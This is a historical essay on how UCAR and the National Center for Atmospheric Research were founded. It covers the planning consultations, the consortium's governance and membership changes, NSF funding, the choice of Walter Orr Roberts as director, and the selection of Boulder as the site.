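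### What the consultation could show

Houghton told Waterman that the plan summarized the opinions of perhaps half the scientists doing basic atmospheric research in the country, who agreed "almost without exception" that they needed such an institute. UCAR's later summary of its early records describes a consensus that there was an "overwhelming need." The conferences were less like a vote than either description suggests.

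The organizers had already committed themselves to a national center. Malone and Charney, who made up half of the planning staff, had recommended one to Berkner in November 1957. Charney chaired one of the conferences, and members of the University Committee chaired three more. The organizers decided whom to invite and what to ask. Columbus Iselin, who had opposed the institute in January, is not on the lists, but seven of his Woods Hole colleagues are.

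The questions scientists were asked mattered even more than who was invited. They discussed what an institute could do for their research and what equipment it should have, but the published account does not mention anyone asking them to choose between the institute and $71 million in university grants. Most researchers would welcome free access to aircraft and a large computer, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have given up something else to get it.

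No one can now check how strong the agreement was. The organizers kept no formal proceedings, so that people could speak freely, and wrote the report from their own notes. They published no counts of opinion and no minority statements. They did send a draft to the seventeen conference chairmen for comment, which was a real safeguard because most of the chairmen were not on the committee. The claim to have heard from half the field is also doubtful. It seems to rest on the committee's rough estimate of 300 researchers with doctorates, but the participants included statisticians, astronomers and chemists who probably weren't in that number.

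The conferences were better evidence about equipment. Scientists in different specialties independently needed planes that could reach different heights, computers to handle the measurements, and improved instruments. Many of them worked outside the universities and would not control the institute. The organizers also recorded views that did not help their case, including the chemists' preference for a university home. Much of the field probably wanted shared facilities and was willing to have an institute run them, but the consultation does not show that scientists thought an institute with 108 researchers was the best use of the money.

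Their support also depended on strengthening research at the universities. The committee wrote that everything in the plan assumed this, and that the scientists at the conferences agreed with the Academy committee in putting it first. Yet the plan that Waterman received had a year-by-year budget for the institute and none for the university departments.

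## How the universities formed and governed a joint corporation

The University Committee had no legal standing and could not sign a contract with NSF. In June 1958 it therefore asked the fourteen universities to form a corporation that could sign one and would also govern the institute. Henry Houghton wrote to the university presidents. According to Hallgren, the replies ranged from the strong enthusiasm of Raymond Allen, chancellor of the University of California, Los Angeles, to the "definite reservations" of P. Stewart Macaulay, provost of Johns Hopkins.

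Hallgren doesn't say what worried Macaulay, but every university had reason to hesitate. They competed with each other for students, professors and federal contracts, and the institute might compete with all of them. Their leaders also did not all expect the same thing from it. In statements that the University Committee on Atmospheric Research printed with its plan, Chicago's chancellor, Lawrence Kimpton, said the institute should "augment rather than supplant" university research. Eric Walker, the president of Penn State, praised the attempt "to supplant individual effort with cooperative effort."

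### The agreement of July 1958

A scientist and an administrator from each of the fourteen universities met at Penn State on 18 and 19 July. They drafted an Agreement for Cooperation in Atmospheric Research, which each university's governing body then had to approve. Its main terms were:

- The agreement would take effect once seven universities had signed it.
- Each university would pay $2,500 into a trust fund at MIT to cover the cost of setting up the corporation.
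- After that, a university might owe up to $2,000 a year for five years, but it took on no other financial liability.
- A university could withdraw before incorporation and get its money back, less its share of the expenses.

Rival universities could accept these terms without trusting each other very much. Each risked at most $12,500. If all fourteen had paid the maximum, they would have raised $175,000, about a quarter of one percent of the institute's planned six-year budget. The seven-signature rule meant that no university could stop the others by refusing to sign, and none would have to found a national laboratory with only one or two partners.

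The universities would jointly control a corporation, and the federal government would pay for nearly everything the corporation ran. NSF also wanted this arrangement and, according to the agreement, had encouraged the universities to incorporate.

Chicago, Wisconsin and Texas A&M approved the agreement by the end of July, and at least seven universities had done so by mid-September. Johns Hopkins also signed, despite Macaulay's reservations. On 9 October, twelve universities announced their plans to more than a thousand business leaders at a New York Board of Trade dinner.

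The two missing universities were Florida State and Washington, which had found they could not legally join such a corporation at that time. Both still supported the plan and sent representatives to Ann Arbor on 5 December, when the other twelve chose the name University Corporation for Atmospheric Research and agreed on its bylaws.

Houghton then hired a Boston lawyer, John Woolsey, who advised that individuals would have to create the corporation, because most universities faced legal restrictions on doing so themselves. Since the institute did not yet have a site, Woolsey recommended Delaware, where the procedure was cheap and well established. Houghton and his colleagues filed the certificate there on 16 March 1959, and three days later the incorporators elected the universities as members. This allowed Florida State, which was legally barred only from being an incorporator, to join the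 other twelve as an original member. Washington became the fourteenth member in April 1960.

Later accounts sometimes confuse these dates. A UCAR archives page dates the incorporation to 1960, with fourteen founding members, but lists the certificate of incorporation under 1959. NCAR's *Early Days* describes a photograph of the first trustees' meeting, on 2 April 1959, as showing the "original 14 members," but by Hallgren's account there were thirteen members at the time.

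### Two trustees for each university

Under the bylaws, the head of each university appointed two trustees, one scientist and one administrator, and could replace them at any time. Every university had the same number of votes, whatever the size of its department. The board could also elect up to five trustees-at-large, who did not represent a member university. Trustees-at-large normally served three years, could not serve two terms in a row, and could not be officers of the corporation. With thirteen member universities, the board could have up to 31 trustees. Changing the bylaws required the votes of two-thirds of all trustees.

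The full board met only twice a year. An executive committee, which met at least four times a year, acted in its place between meetings. The committee consisted of nine elected trustees and the chairman of the board, with no more than one person from any university and no more than one trustee-at-large. A director would be the corporation's chief executive.

The scientists could judge the research, and the administrators knew what their universities could commit to. The administrators had already shown they were willing to delay the scientists' plan for the institute. Houghton was anxious to submit at least a preliminary version to the National Science Board in January 1959, but Macaulay and two others whom the universities had asked to review it insisted on waiting until March so that they and the other members could examine it properly. They reviewed the report and budget in detail before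 approving both. Macaulay joined the first executive committee that April.

The universities had equal votes on the board, but some had a larger part than others in running the corporation. The first executive committee, including Houghton as chairman, had members from nine of the thirteen universities, and none from California, Penn State, Saint Louis or Wisconsin. The committee reviewed the NSF contract in detail, recommended a site and approved senior appointments, so a founding university without a member on it was absent for much of the work.

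### Other university consortia

UCAR's founders could look to three existing consortia. Associated Universities, which nine northeastern universities had formed in 1946, ran Brookhaven for the Atomic Energy Commission. The Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy (AURA), founded in 1957, was building a national observatory in Arizona with NSF money. The Midwestern Universities Research Association (MURA) was designing a particle accelerator that it hoped the government would build in its region.

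UCAR had close ties to the first of these through that consortium's president, Lloyd Berkner, and through Cornell, Johns Hopkins and MIT, which belonged to both. But the borrowing Hallgren records was mostly administrative. UCAR's lawyer, Roy Wilkinson, visited Brookhaven in September 1959 to ask about tax exemption and personnel policies, and a committee used MURA and AURA as models for employee benefits. UCAR had adopted its bylaws by then.

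UCAR's members were universities rather than individuals, and its board included both scientists and administrators. Hallgren calls this structure unique in 1959, but Associated Universities had already put a scientist and an administrator from each of its universities on its board.

A consortium gave the government a single contractor to hold responsible, and its trustees came from universities whose scientists would use the equipment. MURA offered the government less, because it had a design team but no national laboratory to run. The members of Associated Universities and AURA helped manage the shared machines and telescopes. MURA's members gained a shared technical staff and a stronger claim to a large accelerator, but the government never built it. Scientists from other universities could apply to use Brookhaven's machines or AURA's telescopes, but their universities had no vote on how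 these facilities were run.

UCAR made outsiders a similar offer. The University Committee had promised in June 1958 that the institute would be open on an equal basis to qualified scientists from all universities and other organizations. But UCAR's purposes went beyond running a laboratory, and the 1958 agreement listed support for research at individual universities first and the institute third. A department that only wanted to use an aircraft could manage without a vote, but it had better grounds for complaint when a corporation it could not join proposed to promote university research across its whole field.

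### The limit of fourteen

The trustees met at Cornell in October 1959 and discussed admitting new members. A committee led by Thomas Malone recommended a limit of sixteen universities for the immediate future, but the executive committee reduced it to fourteen, which left room only for Washington. The trustees reasoned that non-members could use anything UCAR built, and agreed to reconsider in two years. Some trustees wanted a small, efficient management group, while others wanted a board that represented the nation.

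When the two years were up, they appointed a committee under George Benton of Johns Hopkins. It reported in June 1962 that 20 to 25 institutions were interested in the atmospheric sciences. By October, about ten universities wanted to join. The founding members had once been almost the only universities with doctoral programs in the field, but others had since started their own and considered membership prestigious.

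Benton's committee described two options. UCAR could keep its existing membership and make clear that everybody could use the center, or it could admit every interested university that met academic standards and eventually let the members elect a board of ten or twelve people with six-year terms. The committee was divided and recommended neither.

Opponents of expansion feared that a larger membership would make management less effective and that each university would feel less responsible for the result. Some trustees argued that other universities would no longer feel obliged to ask for admission if they really understood what UCAR and the center did. Those in favor pointed out that membership had real advantages and that UCAR needed to rally support for the atmospheric sciences across the country. Earl Droessler, who represented NSF at these meetings, agreed that a broader UCAR would win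 support more easily.

The argument about efficiency was weaker than it looked, because more members would have enlarged the board's twice-yearly meetings without necessarily changing who managed the center between them. The full board was already too large to supervise the center closely, so it had an executive committee, which could have stayed at ten people however many universities joined.

Houghton warned in 1962 that if universities took turns on the board, they might not feel a continuing responsibility for the center. A university's permanent trustees knew the center's history and had to live with their earlier decisions. He suggested instead that new universities become associate members, with a council that would elect some of the trustees-at-large. This would have brought them in without giving them the founders' power.

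### The Council of Members

Benton's committee met scientists from four non-member universities (Minnesota, Utah, Colorado State and Nevada), although some trustees had reservations about consulting outsiders. J. Vern Hales represented Utah. The University Committee had decided in February 1958 to invite him to join its planning, but Utah had not become one of the fourteen.

The committee concluded in April 1963 that the outsiders felt too strongly about UCAR's structure for any further delay. But it also thought that a quick change in management was neither feasible nor desirable. The board accepted the committee's compromise, which was close to Houghton's idea. UCAR would admit any university that met its standards, and each member would appoint one person to a new Council of Members. The board would keep its existing form and full legal responsibility for management.

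At first the trustees planned to consider only universities that had awarded at least two doctorates in atmospheric science in the previous three years. In April 1964 they relaxed this rule so that universities with newer programs could qualify. An applicant then had to show a "clear and continuing commitment" to doctoral work in the field and evidence of scholarly productivity. The University of Colorado joined that month. Colorado State, Texas, Alaska and Utah followed in October 1964, Minnesota and Hawaii in April 1965, and Denver and Oklahoma in April 1966, which brought the total to 23.

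The council first met on 12 October 1964, with fifteen councilors, all scientists. It reviewed the center's work, nominated trustees-at-large and considered applications for membership. The board made the final decision on nominations and new members. The board's chairman also chaired the council, which could not elect its own officers until 1966.

The council gave the new members influence over scientific questions but little authority over the corporation. One of its committees set up an independent review of the center's research, using anonymous reviewers as NSF did for university proposals, and in 1966 it produced a critical appraisal of the center. But the new members evidently did not receive two trustees each, as the founders had. When the board discussed its own structure again in January 1966, its chairman, Richard Kassander, acknowledged that some universities were worried about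 being asked for support without having a regular part in management decisions.

### An elected board

Kassander appointed Paul Klopsteg, Alan Waterman and William Golden to design a new arrangement for a membership of any size. All three were trustees-at-large, so none had a university's seat to protect. Klopsteg and Waterman had also been senior officials at NSF and had experience of what a funder needed from a contractor, but their appointment meant that two former leaders of the funding agency helped redesign the body that was supposed to give the universities control.

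They proposed that each member university send two representatives to an annual meeting, which would elect a board of fifteen trustees, twelve from member universities and three at-large. Trustees would serve three-year terms, with five seats up for election each year. The board would meet at least four times a year, and its officers and one other trustee would form a small executive committee. All members would have the same rights, and the separate council would be eliminated.

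The trustees strengthened the annual meeting's role in the plan. They gave the meeting the power to amend the bylaws and required the twelve university trustees to come from among the members' representatives. In January 1967 they compared the revised plan with two alternatives that would have given every university one trustee. After much debate they chose the elected board.

Under the original rule, 23 universities would have had 46 trustees, not counting any at large. Allowing one trustee per university would have cut this to 23 and kept every member on the board, so the larger membership did not by itself require an elected board. The trustees gave up guaranteed representation for a board that could stay the same size as membership grew. With only twelve university seats, at least eleven of the 23 members would have no trustee at any given time. The founding universities gave up the most,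 two permanent seats each, and their own trustees were among those who approved the change.

The first results suggest that newer members gained real places on the new board alongside the founders. The old trustees chose its initial members, mainly by carrying over their executive committee, and added two more university trustees and two more at-large. The added university trustees both represented newer members. They were Ray Chamberlain of Colorado State and Walter Saucier, the former wartime trainee, who by then represented Oklahoma. In 1968 the members' representatives held their first election, with eight candidates for four university seats. Two founding universities, Arizona and Chicago, and two newer members, Colorado State and Maryland, won the seats. This is only one election, and a nominating committee chose the candidates.

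The elected board also made further growth much easier. A recent recruitment profile for UCAR's presidency lists 129 member colleges and universities, which would mean a board of 258 if each appointed two trustees.

UCAR thus found a workable way to represent many universities, but in October 1964 the board had limited membership to universities and equivalent academic institutions. This rule excluded the Weather Bureau, the military laboratories and private companies, even though most American meteorologists had worked for the government when the planning began. After 1967, scientists from these organizations could serve on the board only in its three at-large seats.

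## The funder's doubts, the choice of director and the contract, 1959 to 1960

When UCAR's trustees first met, in Tucson on 2 April 1959, they wanted to hire a full-time director soon after 1 July if NSF had the money by then. They took more than a year to appoint one, and NSF did not sign a contract until June 1960. In the meantime, Congress almost cut the institute from the federal budget. The National Science Board then agreed to fund only something much smaller than the Blue Book's plan.

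### A line in the budget

NSF had asked Congress for $500,000 for the institute in the fiscal year that began in July 1959. This was less than half the cost of the first year of the Blue Book plan, because NSF had prepared its budget months earlier. NSF officials said they could add money from other parts of the budget, but only if Congress approved the institute's budget line.

In mid-May the House Appropriations Committee deleted the budget line. Hallgren gives no reason for the decision. Henry Houghton, the chairman of UCAR, urged all the trustees to lobby the Senate Appropriations Committee to restore the line, and then the conference committee, where members of both houses settle their differences, to keep it. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 June. The Senate restored the money by the end of June, the conference committee agreed by the end of the summer, and the bill received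 final approval in mid-September. The trustees came from universities in twelve states, which probably helped them reach the right senators.

### The Science Board's smaller plan

The National Academy of Sciences endorsed the basic idea of the institute in mid-July. The National Science Board was less enthusiastic. In early September it authorized NSF to contract with UCAR for up to $500,000 to establish a small scientific staff, and committed NSF to make every effort to cover the staff's expenses until 1965. The staff would plan, stimulate and coordinate research, and manage facilities. The board did not envisage a central research institute, or even putting the facilities in one place.

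The Blue Book had also proposed starting small, with 21 people in the first year, but it planned for the laboratory to grow to 550. The Science Board saw the small group as the whole project. Its members had reservations about a central facility and wondered whether all the effort should go into expanding research at the universities. The Blue Book did little to address this concern, since it budgeted only for the institute. The Board had these doubts even though it had a sympathetic chairman, Detlev Bronk (National Science Foundation, 1959), who had appointed the Academy committee.

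In *Interview with Walter Orr Roberts* (DeVorkin, 1983), Roberts, who became the center's first director, gave another explanation. He remembered the Science Board as very skeptical of the huge set of committees behind the plan. Oceanographers had considered combining Woods Hole, Scripps and several other institutions into one national laboratory and had decided against it. One board member, an oceanographer, thought such institutions should remain separate and compete. But oceanographers already had large research institutions with their own ships, so they had less to gain from a new one than meteorologists did. The plan also had strong supporters on the board, including Julius Stratton, the president of MIT.

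As Roberts remembered it, the Science Board voted to give UCAR no money until it had a director and the director had proposed a program. He suspected that some members were delaying because they hoped the plan would fail. The records that Hallgren used don't support his account of the vote, and members who wanted to stop the institute had no need to promise it support until 1965. But he was right that the funding was delayed. NSF signed no contract until the trustees had chosen a director, and in January 1961 it still had $500,000 unspent from the center's fiscal 1960 money, the same amount that the trustees had fought for in Congress.

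Roberts believed the center would never have existed without the commitment of NSF director Alan Waterman and Randal Robertson, one of his senior colleagues. NSF's staff evidently wanted more than its governing board had approved.

### A new proposal and a new name

Houghton, Thomas Malone and Werner Baum, a trustee from Florida State, discussed the decision with NSF staff and concluded that the Blue Book's schedule would have to change. The schedule had called for a small scientific group to plan the full institute. That group would now also begin research, at a temporary location. In October the trustees generally felt that nothing had basically changed and that aggressive action would still get them what they wanted.

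The new schedule may even have helped them, because a group with research under way would need staff, space and instruments again the following year, whereas one that only planned could disband when it finished.

The trustees also rewrote their proposal to bring it closer to the Science Board's wishes. They put more emphasis on a research program and less on large facilities, but kept the plan for a center. UCAR's lawyer reviewed the text and Robertson read it informally before UCAR submitted it on 16 November 1959. Robertson, a senior NSF official, was helping the universities with a request his own agency would judge, as Paul Klopsteg had done in 1958.

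The trustees' concession was odd because they played down the shared equipment, the stronger part of the Blue Book's case, and kept the laboratory. This made the proposal look cheaper, since buildings and equipment accounted for most of the planned spending in the early years, but it did not answer the objection to a central institute.

At the October meeting the executive committee also changed the name from "National Institute for Atmospheric Research" to "University Center for Atmospheric Research." Hallgren says it did this to make the idea more palatable to the Science Board and NSF. The November proposal used the new name, but a report on possible sites, dated 4 November 1960, already called the institution the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Hallgren does not date this second change, and UCAR's short history of the founding does not mention the name "University Center."

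According to *Interview of Walter Orr Roberts* (Wolf, 1987), Paul Scherer, an early NSF official, thought "University Center" would have been a better name than "National Center". Roberts disagreed, saying that the corporation already had "University" in its name and that "National Center" showed it was looking after the interests of the whole nation as well as the universities.

### The search for a director

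The trustees had agreed in Tucson that the director should be a scientist with administrative ability. Byers, who led the search committee, asked all of them to suggest candidates. James Van Allen, the University of Iowa physicist who had discovered the earth's radiation belts in 1958, generally ranked first. Byers approached him informally and reported in August that Van Allen seemed interested.

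Several of the people running the search were on the list themselves. The executive committee therefore asked a second group, five of its own members, to compare the candidates, including their fellow trustees. Theodore Wright of Cornell, who led this group, also sat on the search committee. The second group also chose Van Allen. The full board approved him in October and authorized Houghton to negotiate, but on 6 November Van Allen asked the trustees to withdraw his name. Later that month they urged him to reconsider, but he refused. According to Roberts, Van Allen was absorbed in space research and preferred to work with a small group.

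The executive committee had decided in August that if Van Allen declined, the same five members, joined by Richard Kassander of Arizona and P. Stewart Macaulay of Johns Hopkins, would find the next candidate. Instead, on 5 January 1960, the three members of the regular search committee, Byers, Kassander and Wright, withdrew as candidates, and the group of five then dissolved itself and left the search to them. Macaulay, who had therefore lost his part in the choice, wrote to Houghton in February to complain.

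The search committee settled on four names:

- Michael Ference, a physicist.
- Herbert Friedman, a physicist who studied the sun with instruments on rockets.
- Thomas Malone, who had organized the planning conferences.
- Walter Orr Roberts, who ran the High Altitude Observatory (HAO), a solar research group in Colorado.

By March, Malone and Ference had said they would decline the post if UCAR offered it. Byers had approached Friedman only tentatively and found him moderately interested. Roberts later said that Friedman was not well enough to do the job. Kassander, who had known Roberts since college, reported that Roberts was definitely interested.

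Roberts remembered the order of events differently. He told DeVorkin that UCAR had offered him the post in November or December 1959 and that he had turned it down. He was happy at HAO, which had about 40 people, and he believed that no organization with more than 45 could work well. He was also unsure about devoting himself entirely to meteorology. Kassander then enlisted Waterman and Quigg Newton, the president of the University of Colorado, to help persuade him, and one night Kassander and Newton talked with Roberts by Newton's fire until about three in the morning. According to the minutes, the trustees did not make a formal offer until April 1960. Roberts was speaking more than twenty years later, and the earlier offer may have been an informal approach after Van Allen withdrew.

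### The trustees' doubts about Roberts

On 17 March the executive committee discussed Kassander's conversations with Roberts. It concluded that some of Roberts's views were incompatible with UCAR's philosophy but that he was still the best prospect. It told the search committee to meet him and "determine whether his philosophy and viewpoints can be altered."

Hallgren does not say which views worried the trustees, but Roberts's account suggests what they were. He recalled that UCAR had agreed the center would not affiliate with any other institution and would have no graduate students. He intended to stay with HAO, which had close ties to the University of Colorado, and he did not want to spend the rest of his life without graduate students. His limit of 45 people was also hard to reconcile with a plan for 550.

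Houghton, Byers and Kassander had a long discussion with Roberts on 29 March and found that they all basically agreed on the nature of the center. The four wanted a strong laboratory in one place, where permanent staff would pursue their own research, and not just a set of facilities for universities to use. They also wanted to encourage research at the universities. Roberts said he wanted to remain in Boulder and have UCAR absorb HAO.

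The Science Board's decision had done little to change the trustees' aims. Six months after the Board declined to envisage a central institute, three of UCAR's leaders chose a director partly on the understanding that he would build one. They had also come to favor a permanent staff more strongly. In its June 1958 report, the University Committee had wanted most of the institute's scientists to be temporary or only "quasi-permanent."

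Roberts answered questions from the full board on 26 April, and the trustees voted unanimously to offer him the directorship. He remained director until 1968 and was also UCAR's president from 1960 to 1973, according to UCAR's *Walter Orr Roberts' vision for the National Center for Atmospheric Research, 1961*. For eight years, therefore, he was both director of the laboratory and chief executive of the corporation that supervised it.

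### Why they chose an astronomer

In *Successfully Navigating Scientific Borderlands and Subcultures* (2014), the historian Joseph Bassi examined why Roberts was chosen as director. Roberts was a respected solar astronomer who, Bassi wrote, had never done research directly in meteorology or atmospheric physics. According to Bassi, Roberts had standing among meteorologists because he studied how the sun might affect the weather, a subject between solar astronomy and meteorology. He also already had a reputation as a successful scientific administrator.

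Roberts's sun-weather work was closer to meteorology than Bassi's description implies. Some scientists thought that droughts on the Great Plains returned every 22 years, in step with the sun's magnetic cycle. Roberts reasoned that nobody would live through enough of these cycles to test the idea statistically. But he thought that if the sun caused droughts, it should also affect the weather slightly within days, and scientists could check thousands of such cases. In the late 1940s he and the meteorologist Richard Craig began comparing atmospheric pressure with the disturbances that solar activity causes in the earth's magnetic field. Craig used punched cards of weather data left over from the Air Force's wartime work. The results were complicated, but they seemed to show pressure patterns changing three to five days after a disturbance. Roberts's group later found a similar relationship in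 the Gulf of Alaska. In 1983 Roberts still considered it real, though small, and nobody had explained it.

Bassi says Roberts took up this research to show private donors that solar research had practical uses. But Roberts, a farmer's son, said he was moved by the dead trees and abandoned farmhouses he saw while driving through the Dust Bowl in 1940. Both motives may be true, since Roberts also raised money for the work from the aviation and oil industries and from Laurance Rockefeller.

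The subject itself is unlikely to have won Roberts the job. He recalled that most meteorologists did not think it respectable, because so many people had published worthless correlations between sunspots and the weather. The most outspoken critic was Jule Charney, who had helped to plan the institute. But Roberts got to know many meteorologists through the research. He hired several for HAO, including Bernhard Haurwitz, a member of the University Committee's early working groups, and invited others to six-week summer seminars. One of these visitors was Edward Lorenz of MIT, who was friendly to the work and had great prestige in the field.

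His record as an administrator was probably more persuasive. *How did a scientific Siberia turn into AstroBoulder?* (Bassi, 2017) describes how Roberts helped turn Harvard's small solar station in Colorado into HAO in 1946. Harvard and the University of Colorado jointly created HAO as a nonprofit corporation with its own trustees, so Roberts had run a laboratory with a structure somewhat like UCAR's for more than a decade. In 1947 Harvard astronomers considered moving the work to a new Air Force observatory in New Mexico. Roberts saved the Colorado operation by proposing that the two sites use complementary instruments and cooperate. He also helped bring a federal radio laboratory to Boulder and was a leading organizer of American work in the International Geophysical Year.

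The simplest reason the trustees chose Roberts is that Van Allen, Malone and Ference had all turned the job down. The trustees were also open to candidates from outside meteorology, since their first choice had been a space physicist, and so was Friedman. The founders wanted to attract physicists, chemists and mathematicians, and Roberts thought the word "meteorology" put good students off, which was why the center's planners preferred "atmospheric sciences." A director from outside the field could help with this. Roberts also came from a university that did not then belong to UCAR, so the members did not have to put one of their own department heads in charge.

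Roberts also had close connections with NSF. He had been one of UCAR's original trustees-at-large but resigned in September 1959 because he was about to chair NSF's advisory panel for the atmospheric sciences. He told Houghton he could do more for the center there if he had no formal tie to UCAR. He later said that his task was to present the case for a center to NSF and the Science Board as objectively as possible, and that he did not then intend to become its director. He said he left the panel when he accepted the post because of the conflict of interest. By this account, he was still advising NSF while Kassander was recruiting him. His advice may have been sound, but NSF could hardly treat it as an independent check on UCAR's proposal.

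Roberts had a modest idea of the center's size, which may have reassured people who feared a huge institute. In his interview with Wolf, he recalled thinking that its budget might eventually reach $6 million a year, which would be "awfully big." The plan in the Blue Book was for more than twice that by 1965. Earl Droessler, who ran NSF's program in atmospheric sciences, kept telling Roberts that he was not ambitious enough.

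### The contract

NSF showed UCAR's executive committee a rough draft of the contract in March 1960, during the search for a director. The universities had created UCAR to run a laboratory, and the trustees complained that the draft seemed to reduce it to an adviser. An advisory role would have suited the small coordinating group that the Science Board had approved, but it would have left NSF in control of the research laboratory that the trustees wanted.

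The draft is a little surprising from an agency led by Waterman. Roberts credited him with helping to set the rules at the Office of Naval Research, which had a reputation for letting scientists choose their own work while still considering national needs. NSF's representatives told the trustees that the draft would go through many revisions and that UCAR could suggest changes.

By the April meeting NSF had removed most of the terms the trustees disliked. The executive committee went through the new draft and wrote a six-page list of the remaining points in order of importance. Someone suggested comparing the contract with those of similar organizations. On 9 June Houghton, Macaulay, the corporation's secretary-treasurer, Michael Farrell, and its lawyer, Roy Wilkinson, went over the final points with NSF.

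NSF and UCAR signed the contract on 20 June 1960, having agreed on every major point except the hold-harmless and patents clauses. A hold-harmless clause commits one party to protect the other against certain claims, for example after an accident, and a patents clause determines who owns inventions. Liability was a practical worry for UCAR, which had almost no money of its own and might one day operate research aircraft. The fiscal year for which Congress had voted the $500,000 would end ten days later, which may be why they did not wait to settle these clauses. UCAR's executive committee approved the contract on 18 July.

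## Why the center was built in Boulder

When UCAR signed its contract with NSF in June 1960, the center had no permanent site. The universities had spent two years working out criteria for choosing one, and a committee had recommended four regions of the country. But the trustees had since chosen a director who wanted to stay in Boulder, and from July they looked only at land around that city.

### The criteria and the four regions

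At their July 1958 meeting, the universities agreed to collect criteria for a site but not to suggest actual places. This probably spared fourteen competitors an early quarrel. In the Blue Book, the University Committee on Atmospheric Research wrote that no single decisive factor had come out of its conferences. It offered these considerations as a starting point:

- Radar would work best away from television and microwave links, in a place with changeable weather and many kinds of rain and snow.
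- Instruments for measuring radiation needed stable foundations, a clear horizon, and large variations in cloud and water vapor. A site near sea level would complement measurements that scientists made higher up.
- The air should be free of local pollution and likely to stay that way.
- Aircraft needed an airport within thirty minutes' drive, with light traffic but enough room for the Air Force's weather jets.
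- Staff and visitors needed good transportation, housing, schools and hospitals, and a nearby university active in the physical and earth sciences.

The planners called temporary housing for visiting scientists a key factor. They also wanted the center to be near industry and commerce, which would be hard to combine with clean air. They did not rank the criteria, so many places could have qualified.

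Werner Baum of Florida State chaired the Site Committee, which reported in October 1959. Hallgren lists the four regions it recommended:

- Eastern Colorado and northeastern New Mexico, between Cheyenne, North Platte, Amarillo and Albuquerque.
- A large part of the Midwest, between Minneapolis, Buffalo and Knoxville.
- Most of New York State, between New York City, Buffalo and Burlington, Vermont.
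- Most of North Carolina, between Chattanooga, Richmond and Wilmington.

Boulder lies at the western edge of the first region, which contained no UCAR university. The list also left out the home towns of several UCAR universities, including MIT, UCLA and Baum's Florida State. The committee evidently did more than nominate its members' campuses, although its other two members came from Chicago and New York University, which were both in the recommended regions.

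The committee wanted the trustees to rule out some of the regions and then let it find a site in one of the others. But Baum advised the trustees to wait. The National Science Board had just approved only a small staff, so UCAR did not need a site soon, and he thought the director should be chosen first. The trustees agreed. This was sensible, since a good candidate might refuse to move to a place that others had picked. It also meant a candidate could bargain over the location before accepting the job.

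### Roberts's conditions and the engineers' study

Roberts wanted the center to be in Boulder and to include HAO. The NCAR Archives' *Walter Orr Roberts* describes these as conditions of his accepting the post of director. In Hallgren's less strict account, Roberts told HAO's trustees in May 1960 that he had urged both on UCAR and that the post would be highly attractive if UCAR agreed. The difference hardly mattered, because UCAR had no other strong candidate who clearly wanted the job.

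Colorado had been a possibility since at least May 1958, when Roberts told HAO's trustees that the proposed institute might come to the state and that HAO might want to affiliate with it. The Blue Book estimated the cost of the institute's building at New England prices and gave adjustments for only two other areas, Denver and Los Angeles. UCAR's executive committee also thought Boulder was a sound choice because it was conveniently located and had the University of Colorado and the National Bureau of Standards' radio laboratory.

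In July 1960 UCAR revived the Site Committee and told it to look at sites in the Boulder area. Baum hired a Denver engineering firm, Ken R. White, to study several of them. A local architect, Tician Papachristou, judged their architectural merits, and a Boulder physicist, Joseph Rush, considered whether they would suit the radar and other radiation instruments. The consultants compared the sites with one another and against the criteria in the Blue Book and later UCAR documents. They clearly preferred Table Mountain, a mesa at the edge of the city, and found that it met most of the criteria.

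The full Site Committee inspected the land in October and unanimously recommended the mesa. The executive committee unanimously accepted the recommendation on 10 October, and the full board did the same the next day. The written report on the site studies is dated 4 November, more than three weeks after the board voted.

The study could have ruled out every local site, but it could not show that Boulder was better than a town in Wisconsin, New York or North Carolina, because UCAR commissioned no study of those places. The site was more than a mile above sea level, so it could not meet every preference in the Blue Book. One of the consultants, Rush, appears to be the J. H. Rush whom Roberts's laboratory, HAO, had named an honorary research associate in 1955. The NCAR Archives' *Selecting Boulder as the Site for NCAR's Headquarters* credits Roberts's appointment with tipping the decision toward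 Boulder and notes that he could see the mesa from his living room.

Boulder had won a federal laboratory in a similar way a decade earlier. In 1949 the National Bureau of Standards was looking for a new home for its radio laboratory. As Bassi recounts, the bureau's site committee narrowed 28 university towns to Palo Alto, Charlottesville and Boulder. Alan Shapley, the committee's unofficial secretary, later admitted that "our minds were already made up" before its members arrived. Shapley had written to Roberts that free land might become important, and Boulder was the only finalist to offer any. The city's Chamber of Commerce then raised the estimated $70,000 needed to buy the 210 acres it had promised.

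UCAR was also offered free land. Colorado's governor, Stephen McNichols, wrote to NSF director Alan Waterman on 7 October 1960, and by the time the trustees voted, the state had promised to provide whatever site they chose. The Bureau had compared cities, however, which UCAR did not do once it had a director.

Accepting Boulder was reasonable because the planners had found no scientific reason to insist on one place, and UCAR gained an experienced director and a working laboratory, the High Altitude Observatory. But the choice made it harder to keep the center independent of any single university, as the planners had wanted, because the observatory was in practice part of the University of Colorado, though legally separate.

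### HAO before the merger

HAO began as an outpost of Harvard. In the 1930s the astronomer Donald Menzel visited Bernard Lyot in France and saw the results of Lyot's coronagraph, a telescope with a disc inside that blocks the bright face of the sun. The disc lets astronomers observe the corona, the sun's faint outer atmosphere, without waiting for an eclipse. The instrument works only if very little stray light reaches the image. Careful optical work reduces the light scattered by the lens, but at the time the only way to escape the light scattered by the air was to observe from high on a mountain.

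Menzel, who came from Leadville, Colorado, chose a site owned by a mining company at nearby Climax, 11,520 feet above sea level. Roberts, then his graduate student, brought the instrument there in 1940 and became the station's only observer. In late 1941 he noticed that strong green light from the corona was connected with the quality of short-wave radio reception. Observing the corona could therefore give early warning of disturbances to military communications. During the war the government classified the work, and the station telegraphed coded reports to Washington every day.

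Harvard brought in the University of Colorado as a partner in 1946 because it did not want to keep running an out-of-state business alone. Roberts moved HAO's headquarters to Boulder the following year. Military and other donors paid for a larger coronagraph but would not pay for a building to put it in. The coronagraph's 26-foot mounting stayed in storage at Climax until Roberts and his executive officer, Robert Low, raised the money. They reached their goal of $149,000 in June 1953.

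Harvard withdrew from HAO in 1954. It could not give HAO more money, and its new administration was closing many off-campus activities. Menzel and Roberts also disagreed about control. Menzel wanted a scientific committee to approve HAO's research proposals before they went to government agencies. Roberts complained that the committee met in Cambridge, that most members could not attend every meeting, and that in practice Menzel made its decisions.

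The University of Colorado then took sole responsibility. It first planned to have its regents replace HAO's trustees, but transferring donated money and property to another corporation would have caused serious legal trouble. HAO therefore kept its corporation but gave it a new name and new bylaws, under which the university's president nominated new trustees and the regents approved them.

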